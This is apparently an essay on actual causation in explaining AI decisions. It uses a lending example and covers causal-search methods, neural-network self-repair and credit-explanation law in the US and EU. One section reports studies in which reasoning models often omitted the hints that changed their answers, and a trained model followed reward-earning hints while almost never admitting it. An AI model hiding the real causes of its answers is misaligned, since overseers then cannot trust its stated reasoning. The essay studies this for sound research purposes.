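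The program decides which sets to test by starting with the outcome and repeatedly replacing variables with their direct causes. Woydt and colleagues call the result a witness map and prove that it contains every actual cause. They present their method as the first guaranteed to find all actual causes and nothing else. Strobel and colleagues prove the same guarantee for their own method, but only for yes/no variables. The number of look-ups can still reach 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that influence the outcome. Woydt and colleagues tested the program on random yes/no models with 3 to 15 variables, not on neural networks.

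### Sampling witness sets

Halpern's definition asks whether any witness set reveals a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues ask how often a randomly chosen one does, which a computer can estimate without trying them all. To score Alice's gender, their program repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw the chance events, such as whether the bank would check this applicant's credit.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes that includes gender, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
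3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values, then run it again with the same chance events and the suspects changed.
4. Record a 1 if the first run ends in a refusal and the second in a loan, and a 0 otherwise.

The score is the average of these records, multiplied by the share of suspect sets that include gender.

In the version where the bank leaves some decisions to chance, Alice's gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without witnesses, credit wrongly ranks above gender, at 0.240 to 0.210. The published calculation seems to multiply by the share of suspect sets twice. Multiplying once, as the definition requires, gives 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit, so gender still ranks higher.

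Credit's score is surprisingly high for a fact that the bank probably never looked at. About nine tenths of it comes from draws in which the program changed gender as well. The original bank, which leaves nothing to chance, shows how this happens. There are six equally likely draws of suspects and witnesses:

| Suspects changed | No witness | "check-failed" held at "no" |
|---|---|---|
| gender | refused | **loan** |
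| credit | refused | refused |
| gender and credit | **loan** | **loan** |

Gender takes part in three of the draws that end in a loan, so it scores 3/6. Credit takes part in two and scores 2/6. Under Halpern's third condition, the pair would not count because gender alone is enough, and credit would score 0. Urbaniak and colleagues want a preempted cause to keep a small share that reflects the chance of the preemption failing, but credit scores 2/6 at this bank even though the preemption cannot fail.

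Even an irrelevant feature, such as the applicant's suburb, would get a positive score if the program sometimes changed it together with gender. In one of their tests, Urbaniak and colleagues included a variable with no influence on the outcome and subtracted its score from the others. An analyst could also tell the program to change only one suspect at a time. Credit would then score 0 at the original bank, but the program would miss causes that consist of several facts. The scores help rank suspects, but a positive score doesn't establish that a suspect was a cause.

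### How far sampling reaches

To test larger models, Urbaniak and colleagues made many copies of the story in which Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. For each bottle, the program had to pick the child whose throw broke it. A search through all combinations hit the one-hour limit at about 17 variables. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. It picked the right child more than 85% of the time up to a size reported as about 60 variables in one part of the paper and 89 in another.

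This result is good but not perfect, since guessing would be right half the time. The test also suits the method, because the bottles don't affect each other and adding witnesses to a set that reveals a cause doesn't stop it from doing so. In a less convenient model, only one witness set out of millions might reveal the cause, and finding it by sampling could take as long as trying them all. A very simple exact search can also handle up to 17 variables. Strobel and colleagues' exact method handled 28 in three minutes, though on different problems and hardware.

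The analyst has to choose which variables to suspect, which may serve as witnesses, how many to draw at once, which replacement values to consider, and how to score a changed outcome. The replacement value is obvious for a yes/no feature, but for income the analyst has to decide whether an extra $100 counts as a different income or only an extra $10,000 does. Urbaniak and colleagues admit that an analyst without a firm view has no principled default, and that a bad choice can shift the scores without warning. An auditor and a lender could both use the method correctly and still disagree about Alice, so each would need to publish their settings along with the scores.

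The program also ran on a working model that estimates house prices, with components trained on millions of data points, so the calculation is feasible for a commercial system. Nobody knows the true causes of those estimates, so this run can't establish whether the scores were right.

### Searching with inputs and outputs alone

The methods above need a causal model. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) describes a responsibility score that requires only sending inputs to a classifier and reading its outputs. The score applies Chockler and Halpern's scale to input features, so a feature that can reverse the output only if two others also change scores 1/3.

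This doesn't avoid the problem of size, since calculating the score is intractable even for yes/no features. At both banks, it also assigns 1/2 each to Alice's gender and her credit, as in the one-equation model.

Bertossi connects these scores with an older branch of AI that diagnoses faulty equipment. Suppose an AND gate in a circuit feeds an OR gate whose other input is 1. The output should be 1, but it is 0. A faulty OR gate would explain this, but a faulty AND gate alone would not. Bertossi shows that a component is an actual cause of the contradiction between the expected and the observed behaviour exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. Engineers can make such a diagnosis because they know how the parts connect, but an outsider who only sends applications to Alice's bank doesn't know how the parts of its system connect.

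Image classifiers are the most developed application of the black-box approach. ReX, a program by Hana Chockler and colleagues, divides a picture into a few regions, covers different combinations of them, and records which combinations leave the label unchanged. It uses these results to estimate each region's responsibility for the label. It then subdivides the most responsible regions and repeats the process, using several random divisions so that the result does not depend on how the picture was first divided. Finally, it adds pixels back in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label. These pixels form a small part of the picture that is enough for the label, although not always the smallest such part.

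This avoids testing every subset of a picture's pixels, which nobody could do. But the causal model behind it has only two levels, the pixels and the label. If a classifier recognised a bird by its beak and therefore never used the feet, covering parts of the picture could show that either feature was enough for the label, but not which one the classifier had used.

In *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), Chockler and Halpern examined how well Halpern's definition of explanation suits image classifiers. They found that Mothilal and colleagues, who say they use the definition, had replaced its necessity condition with a stronger one. They also point out that the definition lets a person restrict which possibilities to consider. This helps explain why a classifier labelled a scan as having no tumour, when there is no region to point to. For example, a doctor interested only in tumours above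 a certain size has fewer alternatives to rule out.

### What each method has to be given

Whether a method can tell Alice why the bank refused her depends mainly on what it has to work with.

| Method | What it needs | Could it separate the two banks? |
|---|---|---|
| Strobel and colleagues | the network and a causal model of its inputs | only if the skipped check is one of the variables |
| Woydt and colleagues | a complete causal model | yes |
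| Urbaniak and colleagues | a causal model with probabilities that a computer can run | yes, if the skipped check can be a witness |
| Bertossi's responsibility score | inputs and outputs | no |
| ReX | inputs and outputs | no |

None of the first three methods discovers the causal model. Strobel and colleagues assume that theirs is correct, and Woydt and colleagues treat obtaining one as a separate problem. Urbaniak and colleagues warn that a mistaken model produces mistaken scores with no sign of the error. A lender that wrote its own decision rules could easily supply the causal model, but an applicant couldn't, and an outside auditor would need the lender's cooperation.

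The evaluations of these three methods also didn't include lay users. They measured speed and, in some cases, whether the program found causes already known from the equations. So we don't know whether someone like Alice would understand the results or prefer them to SHAP scores.

### Backup components in neural networks

Anyone who has a trained neural network's files can record the value of every internal unit and change it during a run. Researchers often test whether a component matters by switching it off and seeing whether the output changes, which is the but-for test applied inside the network. This test fails when another component takes over for the one switched off.

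Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it correctly completes with "Mary". They identified a few attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they switched off all these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now did the copying.

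The original heads can have caused the answer even if switching them off produces only a small drop, just as Suzy broke the bottle even though Billy's stone would have broken it otherwise. Halpern's definition suggests testing this by switching the original heads off while holding the backup heads at the values they had in the normal run. If the answer now changes, the original heads were a cause of it. Researchers already do something similar when they freeze other components to measure a component's direct effect.

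Backups also occur in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, later layers partly made up for the loss, even though nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found the same in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one input to the next. Part of it came from a later step that rescales the signal, rather than from a backup component. Removing a head changes the signal's overall size, and the rescaling then strengthens whatever is left.

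This last finding makes the definition harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether the rescaling step is a variable that can serve as a witness. The credit check in the bank example is an obvious step, but a network has no labelled steps, so researchers could get different causes depending on whether they treat single units, attention heads or whole layers as the variables. Networks also have far too many variables for the exact methods. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and 3¹⁴⁴ has 69 digits.

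### The reasons that language models state

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Even a lay user can read this text to look for why the model gave its answer, but the text is itself an output and may leave out something that influenced the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what caused its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, although some switches would have happened by chance. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

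Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. In a second experiment, they trained a model on six tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

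These results show that a stated reason can omit a but-for cause, and often did in these models, but not that written reasoning is useless. A model can follow a professor's remark without writing anything down because there is nothing to work out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model needed several steps to work out the answer from the hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed it using the hint.

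Hint tests also cover only the easy cases of actual causation. The researchers keep the questions on which the hint changed the answer and drop those on which the model would have chosen the same option anyway. In some of the dropped cases, the model may have followed the hint without working out the answer, just as the Old Boys' Club Bank rejected Alice without looking at her credit. The answer is the same with and without the hint, so comparing the two cannot reveal this. A researcher would have to look inside the model to see whether it had worked out the answer and, if it hadn't, remove the hint while holding that part of the computation fixed.

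## The argument that explanations need actual causes

The case for building explanations of AI decisions around actual causes comes down to three claims:

1. A lay user who asks why a system produced an outcome is asking about that outcome, not about what the system generally does.
2. Only the actual causes of the outcome answer that question.
3. Attribution scores and general statements do not supply the actual causes.

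If all three claims are true, the usual XAI methods don't answer the question lay users ask. By focusing on everyday explanations, Miller assumes that users ask about particular outcomes. Beckers comes close to saying that explanations must give actual causes. He thinks the most relevant lesson XAI can take from the literature on causation is that a causal explanation of an outcome gives its actual causes. Urbaniak and colleagues invented the Old Boys' Club Bank to show what attribution scores can miss. All three claims are too strong, but a weaker argument holds.

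### What people want an explanation for

An applicant who asks a lender "why did you refuse me?" may want recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision in future. The applicant may also want to predict how the lender will treat a partner or a friend, or to find grounds for a complaint. The experiments with lay users do not show what people usually mean by the question.

Guo, Hullman and Ustun argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) that researchers should decide what an explanation is for before they design or evaluate it. They use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to value an explanation by how much it could improve someone's performance on a particular task.

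Alice's case shows how much the task matters. Suppose she thinks her bank is equally likely to work like the Old Boys' Club Bank or like the mirror bank, and is deciding whether to complain that it refused her for being a woman. A justified complaint is worth 1, an unjustified one is worth -1, and not complaining is worth 0. With no further information, complaining is worth 0 on average. If she learns the actual cause, she will complain only when the complaint is justified, which is worth 1/2 on average. Her SHAP scores and the counterfactual explanation that a man with good credit would have got the loan are worth nothing for this decision, because both are the same at either bank.

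Now suppose she is deciding whether to spend a year improving her credit record before applying to the same bank again. The counterfactual explanation is useful here because it suggests that good credit may not be enough for a woman. At the mirror bank, the actual cause is her bad credit, and hearing only this would encourage her to waste the year.

### Beckers's three kinds of explanation

Beckers separates the purposes of explanation more formally. In his lending example, approval requires income plus five times savings to exceed 225,000, and savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. The safety deposit box in the example predicts approvals but is no use as advice, so he distinguishes three kinds of explanation that can guide action.

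A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee a result. For example, an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough for a loan. But an applicant who heard only that this income and deposit were enough might spend 20,000 of the savings. The total would then fall to 150,000 and the bank would refuse the loan. Beckers therefore wants a sufficient explanation to specify which other variables people must leave alone, in this case the savings.

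A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different result. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000. If the savings stayed the same, the applicant would need an income of just over 100,000. But a higher income also raises savings, and with that included, just over 85,000 is enough. Both figures are correct, but an applicant who reaches the lower one and spends the extra savings will be refused again.

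Beckers's third kind of explanation gives actual causes, which he defines as parts of a good sufficient explanation that some alternative could not have replaced. Suppose an applicant has an income of 250,000, an initial deposit of 50,000 and therefore savings of 125,000. The bank would have approved this applicant at any income, because the deposit alone adds 250,000 to the total, so no change of income gives a counterfactual explanation. But an income of 250,000 also guarantees the loan by itself, and an income of 200,000 would not. By Beckers's definition, having the higher income rather than the lower one is therefore an actual cause of the approval. This is useful to an applicant who is considering taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending all the savings.

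Beckers gives an example in which a sufficient explanation would not do as well as an actual cause. A short circuit starts a fire in an office, the fire sets off the sprinklers, and the sprinklers put it out before the building burns down. If the sprinklers work, a fire guarantees that the building survives, but starting one would be a bad way to protect the building. Beckers's definition does not count the fire as a cause of the building's survival, because having no fire would have guaranteed the same result without relying on the sprinklers.

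Actual causes can help with some decisions about the future, but people often need another kind of explanation. A defender of the argument can reply that "how do I get a loan?" and "why did you refuse me?" are different questions, even if people use the same words for both. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the argument to people who want to understand or challenge a decision the system has already made. Legislators and courts have had to decide what explanation these people should get.

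### What US lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, and requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion among bankers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. However, the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

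Some lenders score an application and then have an employee review it. If the applicant fails one stage, the commentary requires the lender to take its reasons from that stage, even if the other stage considered the same factors. If a single fact leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

These rules give the right answer about Alice at both banks. The Old Boys' Club Bank refuses women automatically, so it would have to name her gender and could not name her credit, which it never considered. The mirror bank would have to name her credit. These are the causes that Halpern's definition identifies, although the commentary contains no theory of causation. (A lender that gave the first of these reasons would of course be admitting to illegal discrimination.)

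The commentary is much more permissive about scores. It describes two ways for a lender to select its reasons and also accepts any method with similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. These comparisons can give different answers. Consider again the lender that refuses anyone with fewer than 50 points, and suppose that it scores only income and time in the current job:

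| | Income | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 24 | 26 | 50 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost 20 points on income and 5 on time in the job. Compared with people who only just passed, the loss was 4 points on income and 11 on time in the job. A lender giving only one reason could apparently choose either. But a score of 26 for time in the job would have raised the total only to 46, and the lender would still have refused the loan, whereas an average income would have raised the total to 55.

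The comparison with all applicants is an attribution score. For a simple sum like this one, SHAP with interventional removal gives the same −20 and −5. US law therefore accepts attribution scores as reasons when a lender adds up points, but requires something close to actual causes when the lender decides in stages.

The commentary also separates the reasons for a refusal from the reasons for a low credit score. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five in some cases. Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. The distinction makes sense because the score may be only one of the things the lender considered.

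The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to describe the procedure it had actually applied to a refused customer (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). Earlier, the firm had told her the score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at the score. Alice would be in much the same position if her bank told her only that gender and credit each scored 1/8.

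A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to say what the customer should receive. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

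The Court of Justice put more weight on whether the customer could understand the explanation. It also dealt with trade secrets, which Dun & Bradstreet had cited as its reason for not saying more. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests of both sides. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets in all cases. So even if Alice could not see her bank's procedure, a court could find out whether the bank had looked at her credit.

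Alice could work out the actual cause from a description of the procedure, but not from being told how far different data would have changed the result, as the court also suggested. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports a later, narrower ruling that the statistics behind a credit score are not the person's own data. The Austrian court did not decide whether the person has a right to an explanation of the scoring.

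The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

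In late 2026, Article 86 is of no practical use to a refused applicant. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has a duty under Article 86, as the European Commission explained in a presentation to member states, *Omnibus VII* (Council of the European Union, 2025). Even then, the Act will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly. For now, applicants have to rely on the GDPR.

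Courts will have to decide whether "main elements of the decision" means the actual causes, the features with the highest scores, or the stages of the procedure.

All these laws give people an explanation of the decision in their own case rather than of a system's general behaviour, which supports the claim that people who ask why are asking about a particular outcome. This evidence is indirect, since it shows what legislators and judges thought people should receive. The laws give less support to the claim that explanations must give actual causes, because the US rules accept averages and the EU rules do not define cause.

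### What the concept of actual causation is for

Hitchcock has asked why we need a concept of actual causation, since people can make predictions and decisions without it. With a causal model of the mirror bank, Alice could predict what would happen if she improved her credit without knowing what caused the last refusal. In the abstract of a 2017 UC Irvine talk, *What does Philosophy Need from a Theory of Causation?*, Hitchcock notes that philosophers justify their interest in causation by its importance for responsibility, decision-making, knowledge and much else. He argues that their focus on actual causation is poorly suited to many of these uses.

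Woodward's account of explanation raises a similar doubt. He thinks a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Alice could answer many such questions using a table of how the bank treats all four kinds of applicant, even though the table doesn't identify the cause of any refusal. But she could not learn from it what would happen if an auditor overrode the credit check, which is where the two banks differ.

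One answer to Hitchcock's question is that actual causes are good targets for intervention, and Hitchcock and Knobe defended a view of this kind in 2009. It fits the story of the receptionist's missing pens, because stopping professors from taking pens is a natural way to prevent the problem. But Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, argues that the concept of actual causation also helps us assign responsibility, and that the two purposes can require different concepts. Fischer points out that although Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, someone who wants to keep the bottle whole would have to stop both of them, so stopping Suzy alone is no more useful than stopping Billy alone. Similarly, changing only Alice's gender or only her credit would not get her a loan at either bank.

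Another answer is that people value causes that would have had the same effect in many other circumstances, because knowing about them is useful later. In *Portable Causal Dependence* (2012), Hitchcock describes how he and Lombrozo reached this idea independently. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* likewise discusses robustness, along with necessity and sufficiency, as an influence on which causes people choose to mention.

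This view explains why people care about some causes more than others, but it does not help distinguish Alice's gender from her credit. Both banks refuse every woman and everyone with bad credit, so her gender and her credit generalize equally well to other applicants. A person who cared only about such patterns would be satisfied with the general statement that the bank lends to neither group.

Responsibility gives a better reason to care about the difference. We expect Suzy to pay for the bottle and not Billy, although Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Likewise, if "why did you refuse me?" means "what did you hold against me?", only the actual cause answers the question.

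Even then, giving the actual cause may not be enough. If the mirror bank tells Alice that it refused her for her bad credit, it tells the truth but conceals that it would never have lent to her. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) proposes that a bank's explanation must reveal any prejudicial factor that affects the applicant, even if other factors would have led to the same decision. In the paper's example, the bank must tell a refused applicant that someone who was white and had the same salary would have got the loan. Under this rule, the mirror bank would have to tell Alice about both her credit and its treatment of women.

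A defender could reply that the bank owes Alice this extra information out of fairness, and that the information is not part of why the bank refused her. This reply is consistent, but a defender who makes it concedes that an explanation that gives only actual causes can be seriously misleading.

### Choosing a convenient cause

Since norms influence people's causal judgements, an explainer might pick a norm that produces a convenient cause. The Old Boys' Club Bank could say that Alice's bad credit was the real cause because it departs from what lenders normally accept, whereas being a woman is not abnormal.

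The bank could also use Halpern's proposal to take normality into account, and exclude the abnormal case of a man with bad credit who does not fail its check. Gender alone would then no longer count as a cause. The remaining cause would be gender and credit together, because it is normal for a man with good credit to get a loan. The bank could then emphasise credit, which sounds better than gender.

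One reply is that the bank's rules can't serve as the standard because Alice is objecting to them. An auditor could instead use anti-discrimination law as the standard and treat refusing someone for her gender as abnormal. But then the auditor and the bank must agree on the norms before they can agree on the cause, and analyzing the software can't settle which norms to use.

A safer approach is to leave norms out of the definition, as Halpern did in 2015, and use them only to decide which causes to mention. A lender could still omit an embarrassing cause, but it could not turn a fact that had no influence on the decision into a cause. Omission is a danger when a decision has many minimal causes, as in Strobel and colleagues' food-assistance case, because an official who may report only one or two can easily avoid an awkward one. Rules about what an explanation must include, such as the CFPB's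 requirement to disclose every principal reason, can reduce this danger.

### When scores and general statements are enough

Attribution scores are sometimes enough to identify the actual cause. If a lender adds up points, anyone who knows the cut-off can add each loss back to the total and so identify the low income as the cause for the applicant with 35 points. This method doesn't work for Alice's scores, because at her bank the effect of one fact depends on the other.

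Beckers's results show how much the problem depends on a system's internal structure. He proves that several of his distinctions disappear in a model with only inputs and an output, where no input influences another. In such a model, witnesses make no difference, so a single fact passes Halpern's test only if it passes the but-for test. Every part of a good sufficient explanation also becomes an actual cause by Beckers's own definition, so in the one-equation model of Alice's bank, he would have to count both her gender and her credit as causes.

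Beckers thinks inputs are rarely independent in the world, where income influences savings, for example. But when the question is about a model's own output, an analyst can usually set each input separately. Looking for actual causes will then add little unless the analyst also knows the steps between input and output. Knowing those steps also improves attribution scores. With the result of the skipped check as an extra input, SHAP scored the actual cause highest at each bank. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from the missing information, not from the use of scores.

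General statements can also be enough, depending on what they describe. Alice cannot tell from "Most people with bad credit get refused" whether the bank refused her because of her credit. "We check only men's credit and refuse all women" is just as general, but it describes the bank's procedure, so Alice, who knows she is a woman, can infer why the bank refused her. The Court of Justice required this kind of information about procedure from Dun & Bradstreet.

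### Discrimination across many applicants

For some purposes, general evidence is more useful than any number of actual causes. Suppose a lender refuses everyone without a full-time job and never records gender. If 10% of the men who apply and 40% of the women have no full-time job, the lender refuses women four times as often. The actual cause of each refusal is the lack of a full-time job. A thousand women could receive correct explanations that never mention gender, so the disparity becomes visible only when someone compares the two groups.

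US lawyers call this disparate impact. Until recently, Regulation B referred to an "effects test" prohibiting apparently neutral lending practices that harmed some groups disproportionately, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from a consumer law organisation. The CFPB's July 2026 amendments removed the test. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the agency's view that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never allowed disparate impact claims. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

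Venable reports that the CFPB now focuses on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The reasons for individual decisions therefore matter more in its enforcement. Patterns are still useful evidence, because if a lender secretly takes gender into account, this may show only in how it treats many similar men and women.

Beckers proposes a general definition of fairness based on actual causes. We first decide which causal routes from a protected characteristic to a decision are unfair. A system is fair if no possible applicant would receive a decision caused by that characteristic through unfair routes alone. The Old Boys' Club Bank and the mirror bank are both unfair, since each would refuse a woman with good credit because of her gender. The fairness of the full-time rule depends on whether gender influences working hours in the causal model and whether we consider that route unfair.

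This definition assesses the system, so the result cannot be applied to each person the system refuses. Statistics on how either bank treats women would support a complaint about its lending policy but would not show whether Alice's refusal was an instance of that policy.

### A narrower argument

The argument works if we limit it to people like Alice who want to know whether a particular fact was a reason for a decision:

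1. Some people who ask why a system refused them want to know whether it held a particular fact against them, often because they are considering a complaint.
2. If two or more facts would each have been enough for the refusal, the answer can depend on the steps the system went through.
3. Inputs and outputs alone do not reveal those steps.

Anyone who answers such a person therefore needs to know something about the steps, and should present an attribution score or a counterfactual explanation as the reason only if that knowledge supports it.

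This version does not assume that most lay users want actual causes, which nobody has shown. It also does not require a complete theory of causation, since Halpern's definition, Beckers's definition and the production account give the same result in Alice's case. It requires less computation, because a computer has to test only the fact the person asks about and need not list every cause. Lenders can still use scores to find faults in their models and counterfactual explanations to advise people on what to do next.

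A lender that uses a system whose steps nobody understands, such as a large neural network, may have to admit that it does not know whether gender was a reason. The Old Boys' Club Bank knows its reason, so it can tell Alice that it refused her because she is a woman and never looked at her credit.
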